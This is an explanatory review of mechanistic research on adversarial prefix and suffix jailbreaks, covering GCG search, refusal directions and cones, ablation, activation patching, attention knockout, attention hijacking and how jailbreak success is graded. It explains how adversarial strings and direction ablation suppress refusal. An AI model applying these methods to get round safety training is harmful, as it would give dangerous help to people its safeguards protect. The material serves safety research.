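# Mechanistic explanations of adversarial prefix and suffix jailbreaks in language models

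## Refusal, adversarial strings and the tools for looking inside a model

Developers of chat assistants train their language models to refuse requests for harmful help, such as instructions for making a weapon. A jailbreak is an input that gets the model to answer such a request anyway. People write many jailbreaks by hand, as role-plays or invented scenarios, and a reader can usually see the trick. An adversarial string is a short run of tokens, often unreadable, found by a computer search. When an attacker adds it to a request that the model would have refused, the model complies.

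*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) brought these strings to wide attention. Earlier attempts to find jailbreaks automatically had limited success. The paper's search method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), found strings that worked on small open models, and some of them also worked on the 2023 public versions of ChatGPT, Bard and Claude. Researchers have since used GCG to find most of the strings they study.

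Explaining why gibberish can undo safety training requires studying the model's internal computation, which only people who have its weights can do directly, so the evidence comes from openly released models. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 chat models of up to 72 billion parameters in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, while Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025) did most of their work in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* on a model with 2 billion. Most of the experiments put the adversarial string after the request. Eddoubi, Abdullahi and Hassan (2026) point out in *Beyond Suffixes* that this placement was a convention, and few people had studied other positions in the prompt. Findings about suffixes may not carry over to prefixes, so claims about prefixes need their own evidence.

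### From the request to the first word of the answer

A harmless request illustrates the refusal mechanism as well as a harmful one would. Arditi and colleagues use "List three benefits that yoga has on physical health."

Software first cuts the sentence into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. It then wraps them in a chat template, a set of marker tokens that show where the user's message starts, where it ends and where the assistant's answer begins. The final template tokens, which sit between the end of the message and the start of the answer, will be important later. They are the same for every request, the user never types them, and the model processes them last before it answers.

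Each token starts out as a vector, a long list of numbers, and every layer of the model adds something to it. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe the running total as the residual stream. Two kinds of component write to it: feed-forward blocks, which work on one token's vector at a time, and attention heads, which copy information from earlier tokens to the current one. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, stress that only attention heads move information between positions. So if a string in one place changes an answer that starts in another, the influence has to travel through attention at some point. This is consistent with every rival explanation of these jailbreaks, so showing that attention plays a part does not favour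 any one of them.

An attention head working at position $i$ gives a score $s_{ij}$ to each position $j$ that it may read from. A function called softmax turns the scores into weights:

$$a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{k \le i} e^{s_{ik}}}$$

The head then passes each token's vector through a learned matrix, scales each result by that token's weight, and adds the sum to the residual stream at position $i$.

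The weights are positive and sum to one, so a larger weight on one token leaves less for the others. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a head at the last template token gives two words of the yoga request scores of 2 and 1, and gives a third token a score of 0. The weights are then 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If a fourth token with a score of 3 is added, it gets a weight of 0.64, and the other three weights fall to 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03. Adding a token can therefore reduce the request's share of the weight even when the request and its scores stay the same.

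A large attention weight does not guarantee a large contribution, because the head multiplies the weight by a transformed vector, and some of those vectors are much longer than others. Ferrando and colleagues warn that attention weights alone don't account for these differences in length, which is a reason to be cautious about claims that a model "attends to" one thing more than another.

The sum in the formula stops at $k = i$, which means that a token can draw only on itself and on earlier tokens. In the yoga request, the vector for "yoga" takes nothing from the later word "health", while the final template tokens can draw on the entire message. (A suffix therefore cannot change how the model represents the words before it, whereas a prefix can.)

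After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the last template token into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software uses these probabilities to choose the next token. Google's Gemma 7B began its answer to the yoga request with "Sure". The software appends the chosen token to the input and runs the model again, repeating this until the answer ends. The first few tokens have an outsized influence because each token becomes context for all the later ones.

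### What refusal training changes, and what GCG looks for

After its initial training, a language model predicts how text continues but has no particular tendency to follow or decline instructions. Developers then fine-tune it, either on example conversations or on people's preferences between competing answers, until it follows ordinary instructions and refuses harmful ones. Fine-tuning adjusts the same weights the model uses for everything else. Companies may also run separate filters around a model, but the refusals discussed here are generated by the model itself, one token at a time, through the same process that produced "Sure" in the yoga example. A harmful request instead makes an opening such as "I cannot" likely.

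This training worked well against plain requests in the models that Arditi and colleagues tested, which refused nearly all of 100 harmful ones. It also left an internal feature that researchers can manipulate. When they added a single vector, the "refusal direction", to Gemma 7B's residual stream, the model refused even the yoga request because yoga could be dangerous.

GCG searches for tokens that make the model more likely to open its answer with a phrase that agrees to the request and repeats it. Zou and colleagues reasoned that a model that has begun by agreeing will probably go on to provide the content. The objective doesn't include the rest of the answer, and it has no term for refusal, harm or attention. Because the search doesn't target any particular internal mechanism, the method alone doesn't show how a successful string works inside the model. Researchers therefore needed experiments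 to investigate this, and several explanations could develop in parallel.

### Prefixes, suffixes, prefills and glitch tokens

An adversarial suffix is an adversarial string placed after the request in the user's message, and an adversarial prefix is one placed before it. In both cases, the attacker controls only the user's message, and the model writes the whole answer.

A response prefill comes after the final template tokens, as opening words placed in the model's own answer, which the model then has to continue. Researchers often call these words an "affirmative prefix", which is easy to confuse with an adversarial prefix, but they are usually plain English and need no search. Prefilling also has ordinary uses. Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control* recommended it to developers for purposes such as skipping preambles or holding the model to a data format. That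 advice is out of date for Claude models from version 4.6 onwards, which do not support prefilling, according to a software vendor's changelog, Agno's *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026). Anyone running an openly released model controls the whole input and can still prefill the response, so the technique remains a standard laboratory tool.

A prefill inserts the affirmative opening of the model's response directly, while GCG searches for user text that makes the model produce one. Researchers can compare the two to investigate whether a GCG string does anything beyond producing those first few words.

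Glitch tokens can look as odd as adversarial strings, but they are single items in a model's vocabulary that trigger strange output by their mere presence. When a user asked OpenAI's older model text-davinci-003 to repeat "SolidGoldMagikarp", the best-known example, it output "Distribute". Other glitch tokens lead to misspellings, repeated questions or unrelated text. They are accidents of how a vocabulary and a model fit together, not strings that an optimiser assembled to defeat a refusal. An explanation of glitch tokens would not explain why a string of twenty mostly unremarkable tokens gets a harmful request answered.

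### Watching a model and intervening in it

The simplest way to study a jailbreak is to record the model's internal vectors with and without the adversarial string and compare them. Researchers often train a small classifier, called a probe, to detect some property from the vectors, such as whether the request is harmful. Ferrando and colleagues point out that an accurate probe shows that the vectors carry this information, but not that the model uses it when producing an answer.

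The same problem arises with any correlation. Suppose some internal signal is weaker whenever a string succeeds. The string may have made the model comply by weakening the signal, or it may have caused compliance in some other way and weakened the signal as a side effect. Recording alone cannot distinguish these explanations. Restoring the signal while leaving the string in place might, because if the model then refuses, the weaker signal played a part in its compliance. Most tests of this kind use one or more of three interventions.

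**Ablation** removes a component and looks at what changes. The crude version overwrites the component's output with zeros, and a gentler one uses its average over many inputs. Researchers can also ablate a direction. If $u$ is a vector of length one, then replacing each residual-stream vector $x$ with

$$x' = x - (x \cdot u)\,u$$

deletes whatever $x$ contained along $u$ and leaves the rest alone.

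**Activation patching** replaces internal values in one run of a model with values from another run. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains it with the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The experimenter runs the model on the Louvre prompt and saves its activations, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt and overwrites one component's activation with the saved value. If the prediction shifts from Rome towards Paris, that component carries information about the landmark. The two prompts share grammar, language and topic, so the result is much more specific than that of an ablation, which would disturb all three at once.

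Copying activations from a run that shows some behaviour into one that does not can show that a component is *sufficient* to restore the behaviour, while copying in the other direction tests whether the component is *necessary*. For jailbreaks, an experimenter can copy activations from a successful attack into a failed one on the same request and see whether the model now complies. Ben-Tov and colleagues did this with 300 such pairs.

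**Attention knockout** blocks attention between chosen tokens by setting their attention scores to minus infinity, which softmax turns into a weight of zero. Geva and colleagues introduced it in 2023 to study how GPT-2 and GPT-J complete a sentence such as "Beats Music is owned by". When they blocked attention from the last position to the subject's tokens in the middle and upper layers, the probability of the right answer fell by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other words at earlier layers lowered it by 35% to 45%. Information from the other words apparently reaches the last position first, and information from the subject follows in later layers. Ben-Tov and colleagues later applied the method to adversarial suffixes. They stopped each later part of the text, in turn, from attending to the suffix and counted how many successful attacks then failed.

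Softmax complicates knockout because the remaining attention weights still sum to one, so blocking a suffix increases the weight on all other tokens, including the harmful request. If the attack then fails, the cause might be the loss of the suffix's contribution or the increase in the request's. Information from a blocked token can also still reach its destination through a token in between.

All three tools provide stronger evidence than correlation, but their results still need interpretation. Researchers who work with activation patching are more cautious about what it can prove than *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), which says the method supports "definitive causal claims".

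Heimersheim and Nanda describe models with backup components, which do nothing until an experimenter disables the main component and then perform part of its function. If either of two components can produce a refusal, ablating one changes little, and a reader can wrongly conclude that it plays no role. A patching result also holds only for the kind of prompts used to obtain it. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, found that the choice of metric or contrasting input could lead to quite different conclusions about the same model.

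### Deciding whether an attack succeeded

The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that the model answers under attack. The simplest way to decide whether the model has answered is to search its response for refusal phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI" and count the attack as successful if none appear. This method detects refusals reasonably well but cannot distinguish a harmful answer from nonsense.

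*A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024) compared automated graders with human ratings of 1,361 responses on a scale from 0 to 1. Phrase matching gave scores that were 0.484 higher than the human ones on average. It also tended to rank the jailbreak methods in the wrong order, with a rank correlation of −0.394 against the human ranking. The paper's own grader, StrongREJECT, gives a refusal zero and otherwise averages two ratings, for how specific and how convincing the response is. Its scores were 0.012 too high on average, and those from HarmBench, a classifier trained to recognise harmful behaviour, were 0.013 too high.

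Newer tests give similar results. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six automated graders with human labels on 400 responses, some of them to GCG attacks. StrongREJECT matched the human labels 89.5% of the time and HarmBench 88.3%. A grader called JADES reached 92.3%, though on data from the team that built it. Even good graders differ from human labels on roughly one response in ten, so small differences in success rates deserve little weight.

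Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, applied three graders to attacks on 50 requests. Translating requests into less common languages succeeded 96.0% of the time by phrase matching and 2.7% by StrongREJECT's criteria. On one model, Vicuna, 31 of the 50 responses that they checked had merely translated the request back into English. The GCG results moved a long way too:

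| Model under GCG | No refusal phrase | Fine-tuned classifier | StrongREJECT criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 34% | 4% | 18% |
| Vicuna 7B | 90% | 36% | 34% |
| Qwen3 8B | 74% | 24% | 28% |

With no attack, Vicuna answered 24% of the requests by StrongREJECT's criteria, so GCG added only 10 percentage points, or five requests out of 50. By phrase matching, GCG appeared to add 60 percentage points. Nguyen and colleagues used their own choice of model to apply StrongREJECT's criteria and have not checked its judgments against human ratings, so the exact figures are provisional.

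The choice of judge also matters for research on mechanisms, because an intervention that damages a model can make it produce incoherent text, which phrase matching would count as a jailbreak because it contains no refusal phrase. Arditi and colleagues guarded against this by scoring each response twice, once for refusal phrases and once for harmful content with Llama Guard 2, a classifier from Meta. Ben-Tov and colleagues used StrongREJECT's classifier and counted only scores of 0.65 or more as successes. They also kept a separate category for responses that open with "Sure", the kind of opening GCG optimises for, but then refuse.

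## The view that the string suppresses an internal refusal signal

When a model reads a harmful request, a signal in its residual stream may cause it to refuse. An adversarial string could work by weakening that signal until the model treats the request much as it would a harmless one. Arditi and colleagues argued in 2024 that such a signal exists and controls refusal, and that adversarial strings act on it. Their evidence for the first claim covers 13 models, while their evidence for the second comes from one.

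### Finding the refusal direction

The method is subtraction. Arditi and colleagues ran each model on 128 harmful instructions, drawn from published safety test sets, and 128 harmless ones from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions. For each layer $l$ and each final template token $i$, they averaged the residual-stream vectors over the harmful instructions to get $\mu_i^{(l)}$ and over the harmless ones to get $\nu_i^{(l)}$, and took the difference:

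$$r_i^{(l)} = \mu_i^{(l)} - \nu_i^{(l)}$$

Averaging removes most of what is specific to any one instruction, such as whether it concerns poison or passwords, and leaves what distinguishes the harmful group from the harmless group.

This produces one candidate vector for each combination of layer and template token, so a model with 32 layers and five final template tokens would have 160 candidates. The experimenters chose one by testing them all on another 32 instructions of each kind. They wanted a vector that stopped refusals when they removed it and caused refusals when they added it, but otherwise changed the model's behaviour very little.

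The name "refusal direction" describes what the vector does to behaviour. What it represents is less certain. The two groups of instructions differ in whether the model refuses them, but they also differ in how dangerous or illegal their subjects are, and subtraction cannot separate the two. Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that the direction might stand for "harm" or "danger", or for nothing that has a neat name. (Later work identified a separate harmfulness direction.)

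### Removing the direction and adding it

Arditi and colleagues then tested the chosen vector on new instructions. Their models came from five families (Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3), ranged from 1.8 to 72 billion parameters and covered two kinds of safety training.

In the removal test, deleting the direction from the residual stream at every layer and every token largely stopped the models from refusing a set of 100 harmful instructions, and they gave unsafe answers. In the addition test, adding the direction at a single layer made the models start refusing a set of 100 harmless instructions. So the models needed the direction to refuse, and its presence was enough to make them refuse even harmless instructions.

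General damage to the model is unlikely to explain why deleting this direction stops refusals. After the weights were edited to remove the direction permanently, the models scored about as well as before on most standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, with a consistent drop only on TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions.

### What suppression means in two dimensions

Real residual streams have thousands of dimensions, but two are enough to show what researchers measure. Take a refusal direction of length one, $u = (0.6, 0.8)$, and suppose that a harmful request gives the last template token the activation $x = (4, 3)$. The projection of $x$ onto $u$ measures how much of the signal is present:

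$$x \cdot u = 4 \times 0.6 + 3 \times 0.8 = 4.8$$

Dividing by the length of $x$, which is 5, gives a cosine similarity of 0.96. The cosine is 1 when the activation points exactly along the refusal direction and 0 when it has no component in that direction.

Now suppose an adversarial string shifts the activation to $(4, -2)$. The projection falls to 0.8 and the cosine to about 0.18. Ablation would have reduced the projection to exactly zero, so the string achieves most of the same reduction using only text.

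The string moved the activation by $(0, -5)$, a distance of 5. This movement has a component of 4 units directly against the refusal direction and one of 3 units at right angles to it, and only the first weakens the refusal signal. The cosine, however, also depends on the rest of the vector. If the string also added 10 units in a third dimension, at right angles to both $u$ and the original activation, the projection would stay at 4.8 but the cosine would drop to about 0.43. A lower cosine can therefore mean either that the refusal signal has shrunk or that other parts of the activation have grown.

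### One suffix on one model

For the suffix experiment, Arditi and colleagues used Qwen 1.8B Chat, the smallest of the 13 models, and a single adversarial suffix that worked on it. They took 128 harmful instructions that the model refused and ran each three times: alone, with the adversarial suffix, and with a new random suffix of the same length. At each layer, they measured the cosine similarity between the last token's activation and the refusal direction. For comparison, they ran 128 harmless instructions that the model did not refuse.

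The cosine was high for the harmful instructions and stayed high when a random suffix followed them. With the adversarial suffix, it fell to about the level of the harmless instructions. Any suffix puts more distance between the request and the answer and gives the model more tokens to process, but the random-suffix control showed that these effects were not enough to suppress the signal.

The experiment measured the cosine, which can fall either because the signal shrank or because the rest of the activation grew. Other measurements in the same paper suggest that the signal shrank, because the attention heads that normally write most strongly to the refusal direction wrote much less to it. This result also became the starting point for the attention explanation.

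Arditi and colleagues studied only one model and one suffix, and say that their analysis does not fully explain how suffixes work. Their result is also a correlation, because they found that the refusal signal was weaker when the adversarial suffix was present, but did not restore the signal to see whether the model would refuse again.

### More strings, and a test of cause

In *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) produced 10,000 GCG suffixes for each of four other models (Qwen 2.5 3B, Llama 3.2 1B, Vicuna 13B and Llama 2 7B). They measured how far each suffix moved the activation against the refusal direction and at right angles to it. Suffixes that worked on requests beyond the one they were made for differed from the rest mainly in pushing the activation strongly against the refusal direction. Movement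 at right angles mattered less, and its importance varied by model.

They also found that requests whose activations initially aligned less with the refusal direction were easier to jailbreak. The suppression view predicts this, because such requests produce a weaker signal for the string to suppress. If the string instead bypassed the refusal signal, there would be no obvious reason to expect this result.

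These are still correlations, although there are now a great many of them. The restoration test needed to check whether they are causal already existed. Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024), in *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*, attacked three models with 400 harmful requests, using GCG suffixes, two other automated methods and a set of human-written templates. For each method, they averaged the changes that successful attacks made to the activations. In all but the earliest layers, the average change pointed largely against the refusal direction, far more than chance would explain.

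Yu and colleagues then reran the successful attacks while holding the refusal component at its average value for harmful requests without an attack. The adversarial text was still there, but it could no longer change that component. Attack success fell sharply for all four methods. They report that the quality of the models' text did not suffer, which is important because a model reduced to gibberish would also have stopped giving harmful answers.

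The result suggests that the weaker signal was a cause of compliance and not a side effect. Yu and colleagues restored the signal only to its ordinary strength, and a string that bypassed the signal would still work at that strength. This answers the objection that the refusal direction, which can make a model refuse even a question about yoga, might override whatever else the string was doing. The ablation results also show that losing the signal is enough to stop refusals without any string. So, at least in the models tested, weakening the signal seems to be enough for a jailbreak, and these attacks seem to depend on it.

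This account still doesn't explain how a string of odd tokens reduces the signal. It also treats the signal as a single direction, and this part of the original claim has held up less well.

### Cones of refusal directions

A difference in means gives one vector per layer and token by construction, so it cannot show whether other directions would also work. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) used optimisation to search for other directions in models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. They looked for directions with two properties: adding more of the direction should steadily raise the probability of refusal, and removing it should make the model answer harmful requests without changing its answers to harmless ones.

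Searching for a single direction produced a cleaner one than taking the difference in means. Removing it caused a drop in TruthfulQA performance that was on average 40% smaller than the drop from removing the difference-in-means direction. Some of the damage that Arditi and colleagues saw on that test therefore probably came from other things mixed into their vector.

When they searched for several directions at once, they found whole regions of them. Given basis vectors $b_1, \dots, b_N$ at right angles to one another, a refusal cone consists of every combination

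$$\lambda_1 b_1 + \lambda_2 b_2 + \dots + \lambda_N b_N, \qquad \lambda_i \ge 0$$

apart from the zero vector. With two basis vectors this is a quarter of a plane, the wedge between $b_1$ and $b_2$. The weights cannot be negative because a vector pointing backwards along $b_1$ would work against refusal. For the cone to count, every direction inside it has to control refusal, including the ones in between the basis vectors.

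Wollschläger and colleagues checked this by drawing 256 random directions from each cone and ablating them one at a time. They found working cones of up to five dimensions in every model, but the worst directions in a cone became steadily less effective as the number of dimensions increased. This decline began at lower dimensions in the smaller Qwen 2.5 models, and in Gemma 2 2B the benefit of extra dimensions levelled off at four. Five dimensions was therefore the largest cone they could find with reasonable results, which doesn't mean that the models have five equally good refusal mechanisms.

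### When two directions are independent

A cone might contain five separate mechanisms or five ways of interfering with a single mechanism. The usual test for separate mechanisms is whether the directions are at right angles. If $r \cdot v = 0$, removing $v$ from an activation doesn't change the activation's projection onto $r$.

But this guarantee holds only at the layer where the removal takes place. Every later layer computes its output from the altered activation, and that output can contain less of $r$. Wollschläger and colleagues tested the difference-in-means direction and a second refusal direction at right angles to it, and found that removing either one weakened the other in later layers.

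They therefore proposed a stricter test, *representational independence*. Two directions $\lambda$ and $\mu$ pass it if, at every layer $l$ under study,

$$\cos\left(x^{(l)}, \lambda\right) = \cos\left(x^{(l)}_{-\mu}, \lambda\right) \quad \text{and} \quad \cos\left(x^{(l)}, \mu\right) = \cos\left(x^{(l)}_{-\lambda}, \mu\right)$$

where $x^{(l)}_{-\mu}$ is the activation in a run with $\mu$ removed throughout. In words, removing either direction must leave the model expressing the other as strongly as before. In practice the search penalised departures from these equalities, so the directions it found are only approximately independent.

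Several directions passed the test for independence, and each still controlled refusal clearly better than a random direction, although each additional one tended to be weaker. In Gemma 2 2B, removing independent directions together suppressed more refusals than removing any one of them, and removing four or more suppressed more than removing the difference-in-means direction. Combining difference-in-means vectors from several layers brought no such gain, which suggests that the independent directions capture different parts of the refusal process.

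This evidence does not establish the paper's conclusion that these are distinct mechanisms, because two directions can have no effect on each other and still feed into the same later component that produces the refusal. The search also optimized every direction towards the same target answers, which came from models steered with the difference-in-means direction. Wollschläger and colleagues list the shared targets as a limitation, since these may have kept the search from finding mechanisms that differ more.

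An adversarial suffix can also weaken one of the independent directions. The search for that suffix included weakening the direction as a goal, so the result doesn't show whether ordinary GCG strings usually have this effect.

### Refusal subspaces in Qwen3

Arditi and colleagues tested models from mid-2024 or earlier. In *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP*, Winninger (2026) studied the newer Qwen3 models, which write out their reasoning before they answer, and Qwen 2.5 7B, which does not. Winninger trained a classifier to tell harmful requests from harmless ones by their activations, and kept the directions along which the classifier's output changes fastest. Winninger then removed one, three or five of these directions and counted how many harmful requests the model answered.

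| Model | Nothing removed | Difference in means | One direction | Three directions | Five directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1% | 65% | 77% | 75% | 96% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 20% | 80% | 73% | 72% | 94% |
| Qwen3 4B | 2% | 51% | 52% | 83% | 92% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0% | 7% | 20% | 62% | 73% |
| Qwen3 14B | 0% | 6% | 6% | 17% | 19% |

In the smaller models, one direction does most of the work. In Qwen3 8B it does little, and three are needed to get past half. In Qwen3 14B even five directions leave most refusals in place. Removing up to ten random directions from the two largest models changed nothing, so the gains there do not come from general disruption. (The smallest model did become more compliant with random directions removed, from 22% to 45%, and its figures deserve less trust.)

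Winninger suggests that larger models encode refusal in more dimensions. Size cannot be the whole explanation, because Arditi and colleagues controlled refusal with one direction in a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model. The difference might come from newer safety training, or from the chain of reasoning, since a Qwen3 model can still arrive at a refusal during the many tokens it generates after the point where Winninger measured the directions. The experiments do not distinguish between these possibilities.

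The extra directions also fail half of the original test. Adding the main direction to Qwen3 8B made it refuse harmless requests, but adding the second did so only on some sentences before the output turned to nonsense, and adding the third, fourth or fifth had no clear effect. The extra directions may support refusal without being able to start it, or the method may have picked up something else. Winninger does not claim to know which. He warns that measurement is the study's main weakness, because the two automated judges disagreed on 16% of responses. The study is a single-author workshop paper that used compressed versions of the models, and the Qwen3 14B result in particular needs repeating.

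### Refusals that are not about harm

A model may also refuse because a question makes no sense, because it cannot do what the user wants, or because someone has told it to refuse. If the refusal direction controlled refusal in general, removing it should stop these refusals too.

*On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (Wang, Miehling and colleagues, 2026) compares refusals of harmful requests with refusals that follow an explicit instruction to refuse everything, such as a refusal to explain how nuclear fission differs from fusion. The experiments used Qwen 2.5 3B and Llama 3.1 8B and tried up to five directions at a time. For harmful requests, a single direction was enough both to cause and to stop refusal, and adding more helped very little. Different ways of extracting the direction gave different vectors that worked about equally well, which fits the idea that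 refusal directions form a cone.

Removing the same directions did little to stop the instructed refusals. Removing five directions extracted specifically for those refusals was ineffective on Llama and damaged the text on Qwen. The refusal direction therefore seems specific to refusals that safety training produces. This fits the suspicion that the direction may be related to harm, but it would also fit a model that has learned separate routines for declining dangerous requests and for obeying an instruction to decline.

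In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) divided refusals more finely, into 11 categories that included hate speech, professional advice, incomplete questions and requests that assume the model has a body. They extracted a direction for each category. In Gemma 2 9B, the cosine between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, so they were related but clearly different. Yet adding any one of them, at the strength reported, made Gemma refuse at least 92% of the harmful prompts and 93% of the harmless ones. The choice of direction mainly affected the wording of the refusals, with one direction producing remarks about not being human and another producing short expressions of confusion.

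Removal gave a different picture. No single category's direction stopped more than 14.1% of Gemma's refusals across a mixed set of prompts, while a direction computed from all 11 categories together stopped 81.1%. The corresponding figures for the mixed direction were 69.5% in Llama 3 8B and 87.1% in Qwen 7B. (The paper also says that removing the safety direction made safety refusals collapse, which is hard to square with the 1.8% that it stopped in Gemma on the mixed set.)

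Geometry may account for part of this contrast. If two directions have a cosine of 0.5, adding 10 units along one also adds 5 units along the other, so a strong push in either direction activates both. Removing one direction affects the other much less. An activation of 10 units along the second direction still has 7.5 units along it after the first is deleted. Adding any one of several related directions can therefore have similar effects, even though removing one leaves most of the others in place.

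Joad and colleagues looked for the shared part using sparse autoencoders, networks that break an activation down into a few active features from a large learned set. A core set of features recurred across the categories. Other features appeared in only one or a few categories and were associated with a particular style or subject.

### What remains of the single direction

A few directions, and often just one, are enough to control refusals of harmful requests in most of the models tested, with Qwen3 14B as the clearest exception. This does not show that refusal is one-dimensional. A successful ablation identifies one place where an experimenter can control the behaviour, but there may be other such places, or a good deal of structure behind the one that was found.

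The suppression view can still hold if refusal has more than one dimension, provided that the string weakens enough of the signal for the model to comply. But measuring only the difference-in-means direction misses any effect the string has on the other directions. In Qwen3 8B, for example, removing that direction alone leads to compliance with 7% of harmful requests, so a drop in cosine similarity with that direction would not be enough to explain a successful jailbreak.

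Refusal may depend on so few directions because of the training data. Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, traced the refusal direction of OLMo 2 1B, a small open model, to the training updates that taught it the first token of a refusal. Training examples tend to open refusals in the same few ways, such as "I'm sorry", so the updates repeatedly push the model along the same few directions. In controlled fine-tuning with more varied openings, the changes could spread over more directions, and refusal became harder to remove by ablation. If this holds in larger models, the refusal signal is narrow partly because developers have trained models on so few refusal openings.

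## The view that the string draws attention away from the request

A weaker refusal signal can explain why a model complies, but not how an adversarial string weakens that signal. The final template tokens are the same for every request, so they can get information about the user's message only through attention. If they attend mostly to the adversarial string, they receive less information about the request, and the model has less basis for refusing. Ben-Tov and colleagues call this attention hijacking.

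Under any explanation, the string must influence the answer through attention. The hijacking view also claims that the string supplies most of what the final template tokens receive through attention, and that the request loses influence as a result.

### Crowding out, with numbers

Suppose that an attention head at the last template token reads from a request of four tokens, each with a score of 2, and from one template token with a score of 1. The request's share of the head's attention is

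$$\frac{4e^2}{4e^2 + e^1} \approx \frac{29.6}{32.3} \approx 0.92$$

An attacker then adds two string tokens, each with a score of 5:

$$\frac{4e^2}{4e^2 + e^1 + 2e^5} \approx \frac{29.6}{329.1} \approx 0.09$$

The request's four tokens keep the same scores, but their share of attention falls from 92% to 9%. Two string tokens are enough to cause this because softmax is exponential, so a score three points higher gives each string token about 20 times the weight of a request token.

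Now suppose that this head helps to write the refusal signal. A request token that had all of the head's attention would add 2 units along the refusal direction, and no other token adds anything. The head's output along that direction is then twice the request's share. With these invented numbers, different additions have quite different effects:

| Tokens added after the request | Request's share | Added tokens' share | Output along the refusal direction |
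|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 0% | 1.83 |
| Two, scoring 1 each | 78% | 14% | 1.57 |
| Forty, scoring 1 each | 21% | 77% | 0.42 |
| Two, scoring 5 each | 9% | 90% | 0.18 |

Adding forty ordinary tokens to a prompt reduces attention to the request because attention is spread over more tokens. A drop in attention to the request is therefore weak evidence of hijacking unless researchers compare it with the drop that ordinary text of the same length would cause. The hijacking view is correct only if the string's tokens receive unusually high attention scores.

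A GCG search could plausibly find tokens that draw attention away from the request. Each attention score is the dot product of a query vector from the token that is attending and a key vector from the token being attended to. Changing the string's tokens changes their keys, so a search that tries enough tokens may find some with very high scores. The GCG objective has no attention term, so the search would keep these tokens only if they also made an affirmative opening more likely.

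### Eight heads in Qwen 1.8B Chat

In 2024, Arditi and colleagues looked for this pattern in Qwen 1.8B Chat, in the same experiment where an adversarial suffix lowered the model's refusal signal. They ranked the attention heads by how strongly each head's output projected onto the refusal direction on harmful instructions, and kept the top eight.

When they added the adversarial suffix, these heads' output along the refusal direction fell steeply, but a random suffix of the same length left it largely unchanged. They then summed each head's attention weights from the last token to the request and, separately, to the suffix. The heads mostly attended to the request when the suffix was random, but their attention shifted from the request to the suffix when it was adversarial.

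The random suffix also controls for how the heads were chosen. Arditi and colleagues chose these heads because their output was high on plain harmful instructions, so almost any change to the prompt might be expected to lower it. But adding a random suffix to the same prompts had little effect on the same heads' output.

The result fits the crowding-out example well. With the suffix present, the heads that contribute most to the refusal signal attend less to the request and contribute less to the signal. But nobody restored their attention to the request to see whether the signal recovered, so the suffix might have reduced the heads' output in some other way, with the shift in attention as a by-product.

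The selection of heads also has a weakness, because a component with a large output will usually have a sizeable projection onto many directions, including the refusal direction, even if it has no particular connection with refusal. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026), which traces a safety pathway from attention to the feed-forward blocks, controls for this by measuring how far each module's output favours refusal words such as "sorry" and "cannot" over compliance words such as "sure" and "here". It then repeats the measurement with 16 pairs of arbitrary word lists of the same size and divides the first result by the median of the others. A ratio near one means that the module's output favours refusal words no more strongly than arbitrary words. A similar comparison would strengthen the eight-head analysis.

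Feed-forward blocks may also write much of the refusal signal, but this alone would not count against the attention view, because at the last template token their only information about the request is what attention has brought there. If the attention heads took in less of the request, the blocks would also receive less information about it.

### Blocking the suffix's paths in Gemma 2 2B

Ben-Tov and colleagues tested the route directly and with far more strings. They worked mainly with the chat version of Google's Gemma 2 2B, using about 1,200 GCG suffixes and 741 harmful instructions, or nearly 890,000 possible combinations. In a collection this large, the same request often appears in both a successful attack and a failed one, because the suffixes vary in how well they work. Comparing the two attacks controls for the request.

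A suffix can influence the answer through several paths. The final template tokens can attend to it before the answer begins, and each answer token can attend to it afterwards. In 1,000 successful attacks, the researchers used attention knockout to cut one of these paths at a time and let the model generate its answer.

Cutting the path from the suffix to the final template tokens did the most damage to the attacks. The later paths mattered much less. A suffix that the model can no longer read once it has begun to answer can therefore still succeed, because the template tokens have already taken in its effect and the answer tokens can get it from them. Ben-Tov and colleagues call the mechanism "shallow" because it does its work so close to the start of the answer. (They also repeated the knockout with the opening words of the answer already supplied, which bears on whether safety training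 governs only those words.)

Knockout is ambiguous here, as usual, because blocking the two string tokens in the worked example would both remove their contribution and return the request's share of attention from 9% to 92%. On the hijacking view, this recovery matters, but an attack that depended only on what the string contributed would also fail under the same knockout.

Activation patching avoids this problem because it blocks nothing. For 300 matched pairs, the researchers copied the activations at the final template tokens from the successful attack into the failed attack on the same request. The failed attacks then often succeeded. Their prompts still contained the request and the weaker suffix, so the copied activations must have carried what the failed attacks lacked.

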